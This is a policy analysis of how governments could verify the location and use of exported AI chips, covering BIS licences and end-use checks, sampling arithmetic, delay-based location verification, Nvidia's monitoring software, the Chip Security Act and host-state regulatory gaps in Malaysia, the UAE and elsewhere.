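The licences should also give inspectors an inventory to check. If BIS approves 35,000 chips for one company and requires it to report deliveries, an inspector can start with that list. At 72 chips to a rack, G42's allowance would fill about 486 racks, which a small team could count in a few days. The July rule reduces this advantage because it neither caps the number of chips nor requires approved companies to report them.

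A licence also makes clear who is responsible. If chips disappear, BIS can hold the licensed company to account without first working out which reseller last had them, and can cut off the company's supplies. That threat would be weaker against a company that had finished building and no longer wanted more chips, although it would still need repairs and replacements.

### Dependence and sovereignty

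G42's approval could lapse in April 2027, and the UAE cannot prevent this on its own. Defenders of the arrangement can reply that every country buying Nvidia chips depends on American decisions. Malaysia signed no comparable agreement and still became subject to a new licence requirement, while the UAE at least knows when its terms may change.

The UAE has less protection against losing the knowledge gained from verification. If the agreement broke down and American officials stopped receiving reports, the UAE would need its own access to the logs and staff who could read them. It could arrange that access now by requiring operators to send a local regulator a copy of everything they send to BIS. The two governments may already have such an arrangement, but they have not said so.

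One objection is that the agreement infringes Emirati sovereignty, because it lets a foreign government read customer lists and decide who may use computers on Emirati soil. Al Otaiba answers that the UAE already accepts strict safeguards in its civil nuclear programme. The comparison is partly valid, but the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites on behalf of many states. The United States, which does the inspecting in Abu Dhabi, also represents the companies that sell the chips and compete for G42's customers.

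The UAE's consent is a better answer, since it chose these terms and can withdraw from them. But the demand that G42 become a US company goes well beyond inspection. It is hard to see how G42 could meet a strict version of that demand and remain what Microsoft calls the UAE's "sovereign AI company".

### Secrecy and the price of admission

Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of guards, cameras and network connections would help a thief. But BIS could publish what G42 and Humain must report, how often, and what kind of assessor must check them, as it did for operators in its 2024 programme. The Middle East Institute argues that publishing the requirements would give companies a clear roadmap.

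Secrecy also makes it hard to answer suspicions of favouritism. MGX used a digital currency linked to President Trump's family for a $2 billion investment, and Senator Elizabeth Warren called for the commerce secretary to testify about the July rule (ChinaTechNews, *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX*, 2026). Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, dismissed some of the commentary on the rule as inaccurate and said the change would strengthen AI security (Combs, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*, 2026). Published conditions and audit results would support his case better than an interview.

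The Middle East Institute seems optimistic in calling the Gulf approvals a "plug-and-play" framework that East Africa and South Asia could also use. BIS values the UAE's direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, and few countries could offer anything similar. The security standards are also expensive for a small site. The 2024 programme's guidelines, for instance, require a permanent guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response.

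If meeting all the standards cost an operator $10 million a year, one with 35,000 chips would pay about $290 a chip annually. A university with 500 chips would pay $20,000 a chip, nearly half of what Indosat reportedly paid for each of its Blackwell chips.

A poorer state could avoid much of this cost by hosting a company such as Microsoft, which already has compliance staff and can spread their salaries over many countries. The US exemption for companies with American parents would make this easier in the five countries that need the new licence. But the state's own regulator would still have to verify how chips are used in domestically run data centres, and hosting a foreign company would not help it learn what happens there.

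### Results so far

Neither government has published an audit of the Gulf sites, a count of the chips in them or a list of violations. The figure of 21,500 A100 equivalents comes from Microsoft itself. The March statement calls G42's environment a "gold-standard framework", a phrase that G42 also uses, but contains no test results.

The July upgrade is weak evidence that BIS was satisfied with what it had seen, because BIS gave military and commercial reasons for the decision. The absence of a public scandal at the licensed sites is even weaker evidence, because the November 2025 approvals are only a year old and remote use by a hidden customer would be hard to notice.

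BIS could require an independent audit of G42's chips and customers before it decides whether to extend the company's approval in April, and could publish the totals without naming the customers.

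## On-site checks by United States officials

A Gulf operator may have agreed in advance to American inspections as a condition of getting its chips. In most other countries, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has no right of entry, so its officers have to arrange each visit separately. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. Its *Annual Report to Congress* records 1,840 of them, in 73 countries, in the fiscal year that ended on 30 September 2025.

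Only 54 of the 1,840 checks were pre-licence checks, in which an officer looks into a buyer before BIS decides whether to license a sale. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications of goods already shipped. The new country licence for Malaysia and Thailand gives BIS an application that can prompt a pre-licence check, so BIS can now check whether a buyer has a data centre before any servers leave the factory.

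### From shipping records to the rack

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes how a check works. Export compliance specialists in the United States first search shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for transactions that look risky. They select individual transactions, so a data centre that received its servers in 12 shipments might get a visit about only one.

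The auditors examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. They found that specialists searched millions of records largely by hand and in different ways. One searched the previous 12 months of records and another the previous five years. Most did not mention using BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. AI servers shipped directly from Taiwan are even harder to select for checks this way, because they generate no US export filing.

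Next, the specialist notifies the host government, the company or both, and the officer arranges a date through the American embassy. The specialist also asks the exporter for the licence, the export filing, the air waybill or bill of lading, the invoice or purchase order, and a description of the goods. BIS does not insist on these documents, and the auditors' list does not mention serial numbers. Invoices and packing lists often include serial numbers, but for a large order of AI servers the officer would do better to get a complete list of them from the server builder.

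At the site, the officer tries to account for the goods and confirm that the company is using them as intended. For AI servers, that means finding each selected machine in its rack, reading its serial number and matching it with the shipping records. To rule out replicas, a careful officer would also have the operator switch the server on and display the serial numbers that the chips report.

The officer then writes a trip report and recommends a rating, and a supervisor in the United States makes the final decision.

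| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The buyer is using the goods in full compliance with the rules | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | There are signs of a violation, such as diversion | Put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the public Unverified List |

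Of the 676 checks related to Russia and Belarus, 544 were favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS cites the last two groups, almost 20 per cent of the total, as proof that checks work. The checks do find problems, but BIS chose these transactions because they looked suspicious, so the rate cannot be used to estimate how many buyers in general divert goods.

Visits are well suited to exposing buyers that could not use the chips, because an officer needs no technical training to tell a freight forwarder's warehouse from a data centre. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes ALX Solutions, a Californian company that failed a check in Singapore. In August 2025, American prosecutors charged two people with using the company to send AI chips to China through freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia.

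BIS has been less reliable about following up. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (June 2026) covers 642 post-shipment verifications in China and Hong Kong over five years. Staff left 99 of them open for months or years, and never carried out 23 of those. BIS managers learned of this from the auditors, because their case system cannot send reminders. BIS disputed the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, arguing that checks are only one part of enforcement, but accepted the recommendations.

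### What follows a refusal

In 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security named obstructing a check as a ground for adding a company to the Entity List. Obstruction includes denying access, withholding information and giving false answers.

Under an October 2022 policy, if the host government prevents a check, BIS allows 60 days for it to take place and then begins to place the company on the Unverified List, as Torres Trade Law explains. Exporters cannot use licence exceptions to supply a company on that list, and they need a signed statement from it even for goods that require no licence. If the government still has not cooperated after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*.

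BIS put 31 Chinese parties on the Unverified List when it announced the policy, including the memory-chip maker YMTC (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 31, Including YMTC, to Unverified List* (2022)). The threat seems to have had some effect. Verifications for China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in fiscal 2022 to 238 in fiscal 2023, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General. But China also lifted its pandemic travel restrictions in fiscal 2023, and BIS was looking for goods being shipped to Russia through Hong Kong.

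Under the Unverified List rule, BIS may accept another way of establishing that a listed company is genuine when a host government's refusal makes a check impossible (eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations). An inspection by a credible local regulator would be an obvious candidate.

### Officers, countries and money

Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) officers stationed abroad made about 88 per cent of the 2025 checks, or roughly 1,620. The bureau's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists 12 such officers and calls that "far too few". Each officer averaged about 135 checks that year, or more than two a week, besides meeting companies and foreign officials.

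The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists the posts and the countries whose trade rules each post explains. The row for Singapore comes from the bureau's *ECO* page on that office, which gives its full area of responsibility. Both pages are undated, and the first predates the latest expansion.

| Post | Countries |
|---|---|
| Singapore | Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Australia, New Zealand |
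| Dubai | United Arab Emirates, Israel, Malta |
| Beijing (two officers) | China, South Korea |
| Hong Kong | Hong Kong, Japan, Taiwan |
| New Delhi | India, Pakistan |
| Frankfurt (two officers) | European Union, Switzerland |
| Istanbul | Turkey |

Taipei and Helsinki also have officers, and Ottawa has an analyst. The Singapore office covers four of the five countries in the new country licence. The fifth, Brazil, has no office, so checks there depend on visiting officials, such as the two special agents who travel from the United States to countries outside the officers' areas.

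BIS does not publish the share of checks that concern AI chips. Its annual report gives no breakdown by product, and the auditors removed sensitive details from their June report at BIS's request, apparently including the types of goods. A 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on checks involving companies on the Entity List (Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*), but those reports would not give the share either. If one officer in Singapore made 135 checks a year, spread evenly over eight countries, Malaysia, which had 55 data-centre projects in operation in November 2026, would get about 17 checks for goods of every kind.

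Congress raised BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster. Most of the increase went to the enforcement unit, whose funding rose from $87 million in fiscal 2025 (Peters, 2026, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*) to $122 million in fiscal 2026 (Kessler, 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). BIS has requested another significant increase for fiscal 2027 (Mondaq, *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*).

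| | Before the increase | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS budget | $191 million | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $87 million | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 247 | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 12 | 25 | 65 |

On paper, the money has paid for 52 more enforcement positions, including 13 of the 18 that BIS had requested abroad. Kessler, who runs BIS, did not tell Congress whether all 25 overseas posts were filled. Peters, his head of enforcement, said in February that BIS would also spend on data analysis, international partnerships and training, but gave no amounts.

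Nobody has shown that 65 officers would be enough. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, found that BIS had given no analysis to support the staff numbers in its annual requests (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025)). In its May audit, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General asked BIS to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check. BIS refused, saying that an "arbitrary number" would encourage rushed inspections.

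### How many servers to check

For a single site, the number need not be arbitrary. Suppose a hall in Johor should contain 1,800 eight-chip servers, and the operator has secretly sold some of them. If *p* is the missing share, a server picked at random from the list has a probability of 1 − *p* of being present. The probability that *n* random checks find at least one missing server is

*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

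For a 95 per cent chance of finding one, the officer needs

*n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)*

This gives 59 checks (58.4 rounded up) if 5 per cent are missing, and 299 checks (298.1 rounded up) if 1 per cent are missing.

| Share missing | Servers missing out of 1,800 | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Chance that 59 checks find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 180 | 29 | 99.8% |
| 5% | 90 | 59 | 95% |
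| 2% | 36 | 149 | 70% |
| 1% | 18 | 299 | 45% |

The formula assumes the officer might draw the same server twice, so it slightly overstates the number of checks needed. Without repeats, about 275 checks would be enough for the 1 per cent case in this hall. In a hall of 100 servers with five missing, the officer would need 45 checks instead of 59. Above a few thousand servers, the size of the site hardly affects the number of checks.

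If 5 per cent or more of a hall's servers were gone, 59 checks would reveal a missing server at least 95 per cent of the time. Even if the officer finds none missing, 18 servers could still be gone, worth about US$7 million at the price implied by Malaysia's October seizure.

At ten minutes a server, checking 59 servers takes about ten hours and checking 299 takes about 50 hours. An officer who averages more than two visits a week can rarely spend a whole week in one data hall.

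The calculation assumes that the officer picks serial numbers at random from the full list and then goes to those racks. If the operator chooses which aisle to show, the officer may learn nothing about the chips in the next aisle, even after 300 checks.

The list of servers must also be trustworthy, so it should come from the suppliers, as it did in an audit of Megaspeed. If an operator received 2,000 servers, sold 200 and listed only the remaining 1,800, the officer would find every server on the list. The officer must also be able to recognise a replica. If replicas replace all the missing servers and fool the officer half the time, the number of checks needed in the 5 per cent case rises from 59 to 119.

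The test checks for missing machines, so sampling servers cannot reveal a remote customer, who leaves every machine in place. Sampling customer accounts would not solve this, because an operator can leave a customer off a list as easily as a server. Random sampling also works best when there are many offenders, but under the November rule the only offender may be a single large customer. Reading the contracts of all the largest customers would be better, but a visiting American officer can do that only if the operator agrees.

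### Replacing the local regulator

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, argues that smugglers use intermediaries in places with limited enforcement capacity, and that the United States needs more officers abroad to counter them. More officers would help to catch fake buyers, but as visitors they still could not demand a tenant's customer records or stop a lorry leaving with servers. Remote location checks could save them some journeys but would not give them those powers.

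A host state could also greatly reduce inspectors' work by keeping a national register of AI servers by serial number. Only the host state can require every operator to contribute to it. Inspectors could then test whether 1 per cent of the national stock was missing by checking 299 servers drawn at random from the whole country, instead of 299 in every large hall.

Some governments will object on grounds of sovereignty to foreign officers inspecting private buildings. BIS's officers hold diplomatic-service appointments but are also criminal investigators, so what they see in Johor could become evidence in an American court about conduct that is legal in Malaysia. A government has the right to refuse inspections, but under the 2022 policy BIS can then blacklist a company that has done nothing wrong itself.

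The United States would reply that nobody has a right to buy American chips, and that a seller may reasonably ask where they went. This argument works well for new sales, but less well for chips that a company bought years ago, before BIS told it that renting them out might need a licence.

### The case for joint inspections

Joint inspections would partly answer the sovereignty objection. A local officer would lead the visit under local law, and an American officer would bring the manufacturer's serial numbers and observe the count. The visits to Megaspeed's sites show why this could work better than separate checks. Malaysian officers had access to the buildings, while BIS had requested the sales records. Both governments should keep the results. BIS's procedure, as the auditors describe it, has no step for telling the host government what an officer found.

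Joint checks have precedents besides the visit by BIS agents and Singaporean officers to Megaspeed. Under an understanding reached in 2004, China's commerce ministry arranges BIS visits and sends its own officials along, although the delays that led to the 2022 policy show that a host can use this role to delay checks. Argentina and Brazil have a more equal arrangement for nuclear sites. Since the early 1990s, inspectors from each country have checked the other's facilities through a joint agency, alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency. Malaysia and Singapore could do something similar for servers that move between them.

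The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has formal enforcement partnerships mostly with richer allies. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Era for Export Enforcement Likely to Endure, Official Says* lists groups with the G7, with Japan and South Korea, and with four English-speaking allies, and bilateral agreements with the European Union and four countries. None of the five countries in the new licence is on that list. However, BIS says that recent trade agreements with several countries require them to coordinate on export enforcement, and joint inspections could be one way to meet that requirement.

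The main practical danger is that every official who knows about a visit can warn the operator, who might then borrow servers from another site or set up replicas. A standing agreement would reduce this risk if the host government consented once to all visits and the inspectors named the data hall only on the day of the visit.

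## Location checks and usage monitoring

A BIS officer based in Singapore may have time for only about 17 checks a year in Malaysia. Software could check the location of every running AI chip there every day. Some of that software already exists, but it is much better at locating a chip than at identifying who is using it.

### How a delay-based check works

Each advanced AI chip contains a secret cryptographic key that identifies it. To check where a chip is, a "landmark" server at a known location sends it a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip replied, and because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

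Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways. If the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip's distance *d* from the server in kilometres is limited to

*d ≤ 200 × t / 2 = 100 × t*

Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a round trip of 5 milliseconds places the chip within 500 km. Over fibre, a round trip to a chip 2,600 km away, roughly the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen, takes at least 26 milliseconds. Some links are faster because light in air travels about 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious verifier can use that figure instead.

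| Chip's location | Distance from a landmark in Singapore | Fastest reply by fibre | Fastest reply at 300 km per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johor Bahru | 25 km | 0.3 ms | 0.2 ms |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 3.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 9 ms | 6 ms |
| Bangkok | 1,430 km | 14.3 ms | 9.5 ms |
| Shenzhen | 2,600 km | 26 ms | 17.3 ms |

Even on the cautious figure, a 5-millisecond reply rules out Jakarta, Bangkok and Shenzhen. A slow reply proves much less, because either distance or a busy network could cause it. Congestion can only add delay, so the verifier can repeat the test a hundred times and use the fastest reply.

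The time the chip takes to sign also reduces precision. If signing takes 2 of the 5 milliseconds, the chip is within 300 km, but a verifier who does not know the signing time can safely claim only that it is within 500 km. Each unexplained millisecond adds 100 km to this limit, which is why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes the method as having relatively low precision. The method could show that a server had not gone to China, but not that it had stayed in the same hall in Johor. It would miss most in-country transfers, and a verifier using it could easily confuse Johor with Batam.

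A chip that replies to a landmark server in Hanoi within 5 milliseconds could still be in China, because Nanning is about 330 km from Hanoi.

The method is cheap by industry standards. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost under $1 million and a network of landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The top of that range is about the value of the shipment that Malaysian customs intercepted in October 2026.

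Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could still defeat location checks in some cases by manipulating the network route or gaining control of a landmark server. They recommend registering each chip at a specific location and placing landmarks densely near places with a high risk of diversion.

### Chips that never answer

The method does not work during shipping and storage because a chip in a crate cannot reply. It would not have tracked the boxes in the OBON case, but someone with a list of the chips sold to OBON could have noticed if many of them never came online in Thailand.

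Suppose a register lists 10,000 chips for a data hall in Johor, and 9,400 respond to a location check. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 per cent of them a year. At that rate the hall would replace about 45 chips a year, so breakdowns are a poor explanation for the 600 that did not respond. The operator may be waiting for a power connection, or may have sold them.

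Avellar and Grunewald suggest two ways to follow up without sending an inspector. The first is live video, from fixed cameras or from an employee who carries a camera and follows an auditor's instructions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses cameras in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material. Faked video is a growing risk, so the auditor would have to ask for unscripted actions, such as opening a particular rack.

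Another way to check location is to require the owner to send a few randomly chosen chips to an American embassy within 24 to 48 hours. This seems practical for a handful of chips, since data centres already replace faulty ones, but embassy staff would need training and secure storage. The host country's regulator could run the same check at its own office.

### What exists now

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, is the most advanced system that a data centre can install. It lets customers monitor their chips. According to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, the software was to use communication delays with Nvidia's servers to estimate location about as accurately as other internet services do. Those services usually get the country right but are less reliable about the city.

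Nvidia now offers the software free to owners, operators and cloud tenants. A program on each server reports power, temperature, faults and how busy the chips are. It also runs daily checks in which a chip signs measurements of its firmware and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. This should expose a non-working replica or a chip with altered firmware. The signed checks are available only for Blackwell and the later Vera Rubin chips, so H100s and H200s get only the monitoring.

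Nvidia's description of the finished product does not specify how accurately it locates chips, and its signed checks do not measure distance. *5G CATS* (2026), a November paper on controlling chips by location, notes that Nvidia's attestation of a chip's firmware gives no information about the chip's location. Fleet Intelligence groups servers by the physical or cloud location in which the customer enrolled them. A regulator should therefore not treat a label such as "Johor" as a measured location.

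Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler would decline it. TechSpot sees voluntary installation as a serious limit on the software's use against smuggling. If suppliers or regulators required it, a refusal would at least attract attention.

There is less public information about other systems. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary prototype of the delay check has worked on H100s. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a report from two sources that Alphabet tracks its own AI chips across its data centres to guard against theft. This suggests that tracking is feasible, but Alphabet controls both the chips and the buildings, while a regulator in Malaysia would have to deal with tenants who may want the check to fail.

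*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated in June 2025 that governments could use delay checks in two to four years, whereas Avellar and Grunewald think about one year is enough. The prototype and Nvidia's product support the shorter estimate for new chips. Older chips may be harder to secure, because an owner who can restore earlier firmware might remove the check.

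### The Chip Security Act

The United States may soon require some form of tracking. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Congressional leaders then agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the last committee chairman whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December.

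The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reports that the text includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House could vote within days, but the bill was not yet law.

The earlier drafts leave the Commerce Department a lot of choice. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) in June gives the department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the March version, in which periodic on-site audits and location signals each count as such a mechanism. If the final law keeps this wording, the department could comply without requiring any delay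 checks.

Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, reasonably objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits. The March text also requires companies to tell BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of forbidden destinations. It allows but does not require the Commerce Department to keep a record of every exported chip's location and end user. That record would be very useful to Malaysia if the United States shared it.

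The requirement applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so chips already in Johor could remain outside it for years. More intrusive mechanisms would come later still, with two years for the department to assess them and up to two more to require them.

### Records that show use

Shepardson and Freifeld report that the defence bill would also require a licence for remote access to AI chips. Location signals would do little to enforce this requirement, since remote customers use the chips without moving them. Other records come closer to identifying the user.

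| Record | What it can establish | Who holds it | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw | Whether chips are running, and how hard | Utility, landlord, operator; sometimes Nvidia | Reveals the timing and scale of a company's projects |
| Network traffic | How much data moves, when, and between which addresses | Operator and telecoms companies | Exposes the communications of unrelated customers |
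| Allocation and billing records | Who had how many chips, for how long, and who paid | Cloud provider | Customer lists and prices are trade secrets |
| Customer identity checks | The customer's declared owners, managers and purpose | Seller or cloud provider | Contains personal data about owners and directors |
| Signed usage logs | That a particular machine recorded an entry and nobody altered it later | Operator, if it has such a system | Detailed entries could disclose how a model works |

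Power records help to spot changes. A long training run tends to keep thousands of chips busy day and night, whereas a shopping site's power use usually falls when its customers sleep. But a company can also run a trained model all night to process a backlog of documents, so the pattern cannot prove what the chips are doing.

Network records could show a customer in Johor exchanging large volumes of data with an address in Shenzhen. That would be worth asking about, although network addresses can mislead in the same way as login records. Light traffic does not prove local use, because training can run for weeks with little outside traffic once the data has arrived.

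Allocation and billing records are more informative. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers calculate the total work done for each customer, in arithmetic operations:

*total operations = peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds × number of chips*

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that the customer achieves. A customer with 700 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation would perform about 1.7 × 10²³ operations in a week and 1.7 × 10²⁵ in two years. The American licence threshold is the same in both cases. If nobody measures utilisation, guesses could range from 20 to 60 per cent, and the highest estimate of operations would be three times the lowest.

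For the threshold itself, a regulator would need the allocation logs, which show how many chips each customer had at any moment.

These records are most valuable in combination, because an operator that hid a customer from an inspector would also have to hide the computing. Suppose an operator in Johor has 2,000 chips, which provide 1,440,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month. Its bills account for 900,000 chip-hours, but monitoring software shows that the chips were busy for 85 per cent of the month, or 1,224,000 chip-hours. The bills therefore do not account for 324,000 chip-hours of use.

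Customers can pay for chips that they leave idle, so billed hours should normally exceed busy hours. Here at least 324,000 busy hours, the equivalent of 450 chips running all month, have no matching bill. The operator may have used the chips itself, offered a free trial, or served a customer it has not disclosed.

The comparison works only if the operator cannot easily edit the monitoring data. Signed logs could help by protecting entries from later changes, but they would not stop an operator from entering a false customer name.

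Identifying the person behind a name still requires identity checks. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that exporters check risky buyers more thoroughly, using commercial platforms that search company filings for links to restricted parties. These platforms are only as reliable as their data, and a check before the sale cannot reveal who rents the chips a year later. Cloud providers would have to repeat the checks on their own customers.

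To catch customers that split their work among several providers, Avellar and Grunewald suggest that providers share information on a platform like those banks use against fraud. This would be a lot to ask of competitors, though they could limit the sharing to customers above a certain size.

### Surveillance and hidden controls

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the proposed tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and former chip designer who co-sponsors the Act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed with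 Foster that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, says the industry's demand for validation on a global scale creates a catch-22, because nobody can validate a system at that scale without deploying it. This is a good argument against refusing deployment outright, but it doesn't establish how many false alarms a million chips would produce. Nvidia could begin to find out with a trial in a few data centres.

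Some firms that sell location technology also support the Act. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, a news report from June 2026, says proponents expect the Act to make sales to Malaysia and Indonesia safer. These firms stand to gain from a mandate, but host states could too if BIS rewarded them with easier licences.

Another objection, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, is that compulsory location functions would create new vulnerabilities in the systems that use the chips. Any function that communicates with an outside server does give attackers another target. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research organisation CSIS, notes that the draft bill prohibits features that weaken cybersecurity or disable chips without due process. A legal prohibition cannot prevent programming errors, so independent engineers would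 still need to examine the code.

China's main technical suspicion is that American chips contain hidden controls. Its cybersecurity agency has questioned Nvidia about "backdoors" that could give the United States access, and Nvidia denies that they exist (The Decoder). Beijing's diplomats object more broadly to the chip bills. An embassy spokesman warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

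In a delay check, the chip returns a signed number. Nothing in that exchange can switch the chip off or read a customer's files, so the check does not need a hidden control. Nvidia has published the source code of its monitoring program, which it says only reads machine data and cannot change settings. Outsiders can therefore inspect what data leaves the server, though not what Nvidia does with it afterwards.

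The suspicion is harder to dismiss for some later proposals. Foster plans a bill under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate, and *5G CATS* describes hardware that would act against a chip outside its permitted area. A host state could reasonably accept location checks but refuse a remote off switch, especially if its hospitals and banks depended on the chips.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says that delay checks would not enable government surveillance. That is fair, since the checks reveal roughly what the owner has already declared. Usage data are more sensitive because a competitor could use them to tell when a company had started training a large model.

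### What the host regulator would still need

Before using these tools, a regulator in Kuala Lumpur would need a register that links each chip's cryptographic identity to its owner and declared site. Malaysia's proposed disclosure of chip counts would give only a total for each site, which would not show which chip had stopped responding.

A host state would also need a right to the data. Nvidia's customers can download reports on their inventory and its integrity from the company's dashboard. The state could require operators and tenants to submit these reports every month as a condition of doing business, without needing an agreement with Nvidia. A direct feed would be safer, because an operator could edit a downloaded file. The state would need a separate power to obtain customer records, with limits on who may see them and penalties for leaks.

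Monitoring reduces travel, but staff have to investigate the alerts. If a system checked 100,000 chips a day and 0.1 per cent failed for innocent reasons, staff would face 100 false alarms a day. At 20 minutes each, these would take 33 hours, enough to occupy nearly five people full-time. Grouping the alerts by site would help, since one broken cable could make thousands of chips fail the check at once. The staff would need to understand networks and cloud accounts, and a regulator would compete with data centres to hire them.

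The host country would also have to trust a foreign company's system. Nvidia makes the chips, issues their keys, runs the servers that check them and profits from selling more. The host country could reduce this dependence by running its own landmark servers, if Nvidia allowed its chips to respond to them. The regulator could then measure the response delay itself and would rely on Nvidia mainly for the keys and firmware.

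The regulator could also test the system with its own chips. If it quietly moved a server from Johor to Penang, about 600 km from Singapore, the fastest possible reply to a Singapore landmark would rise from under 1 millisecond to about 6 milliseconds. If no alert arrived, it would know not to rely on the system yet.

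## Why political will has not produced capacity

Nvidia already offers free software that could help a Malaysian regulator check chips, but the regulator would have no list of chips to compare the results with and no right to ask who rents them. Other host states have different gaps. This table uses the UAE to represent the Gulf because less information is public about Saudi Arabia.

| | Malaysia | Thailand | Indonesia | Singapore | UAE |
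|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal mandate | AI chips leaving or in transit | Licensing of nuclear goods only, so far | No comprehensive strategic trade law | Strategic goods leaving, in transit or brokered; fraud on suppliers | Own export law, plus terms agreed with the US |
| Importer records | Customs declarations that mix AI servers with other computers | Same | Same | Same, and none for goods billed there but shipped elsewhere | Probably delivery reports to BIS for licensed chips |
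| Ownership data | Company and beneficial-owner registers | Company register; investors' files at the BOI | Company and beneficial-owner registers | Company and beneficial-owner registers | Main recipients named in US approvals |
| Trained staff | Customs officers have found hidden servers; number of permit staff not public | Number not public | Number not public | Experienced customs officers and financial-crime police | Mostly the operators' own |
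| Access to sites | Verification visits, with no duty to show customer records | BOI can enter promoted companies | Ministry can demand access to registered online systems | Police searches for a suspected offence | US reviews, probably; terms not public |
| Technical tools | Electricity comparison, planned | Online system that can block exports, not yet used for AI chips | None reported | Electronic permit system | Operators' logs; live tracking planned |
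| Penalties | Up to 10 years in prison for knowing breaches | Loss of tax breaks; customs penalties | Blocking of unregistered services | Up to 20 years in prison for fraud | Loss of chip supplies |

Penalties look adequate, at least in Malaysia and Singapore, and the company registers are more useful than complaints about opaque ownership suggest. The larger gap is in what information officials are allowed to request. None of the four Southeast Asian governments routinely requires cloud companies to name their customers. Operators in the Gulf probably have to name theirs, but the names go to the US government.

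The entries on staff contain little information because governments publish little about staffing. Mako argues in Fulcrum that several regulators lack "technical expertise and resources". He may well be right, but outsiders cannot check how many specialists these regulators employ.

### Where the gaps come from

Most of these laws come from a campaign against weapons smuggling. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, obliges every state to control exports that could give non-state groups nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Malaysia and Thailand later passed strategic trade laws for that purpose. Fulcrum has noted that some Southeast Asian countries still have no such law.

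Such laws do not cover a company in Shenzhen that rents a server in Johor to train a shopping assistant. To learn about the rental, a ministry would need powers over imports, leases and customer records, which fall under other laws and usually other ministries.

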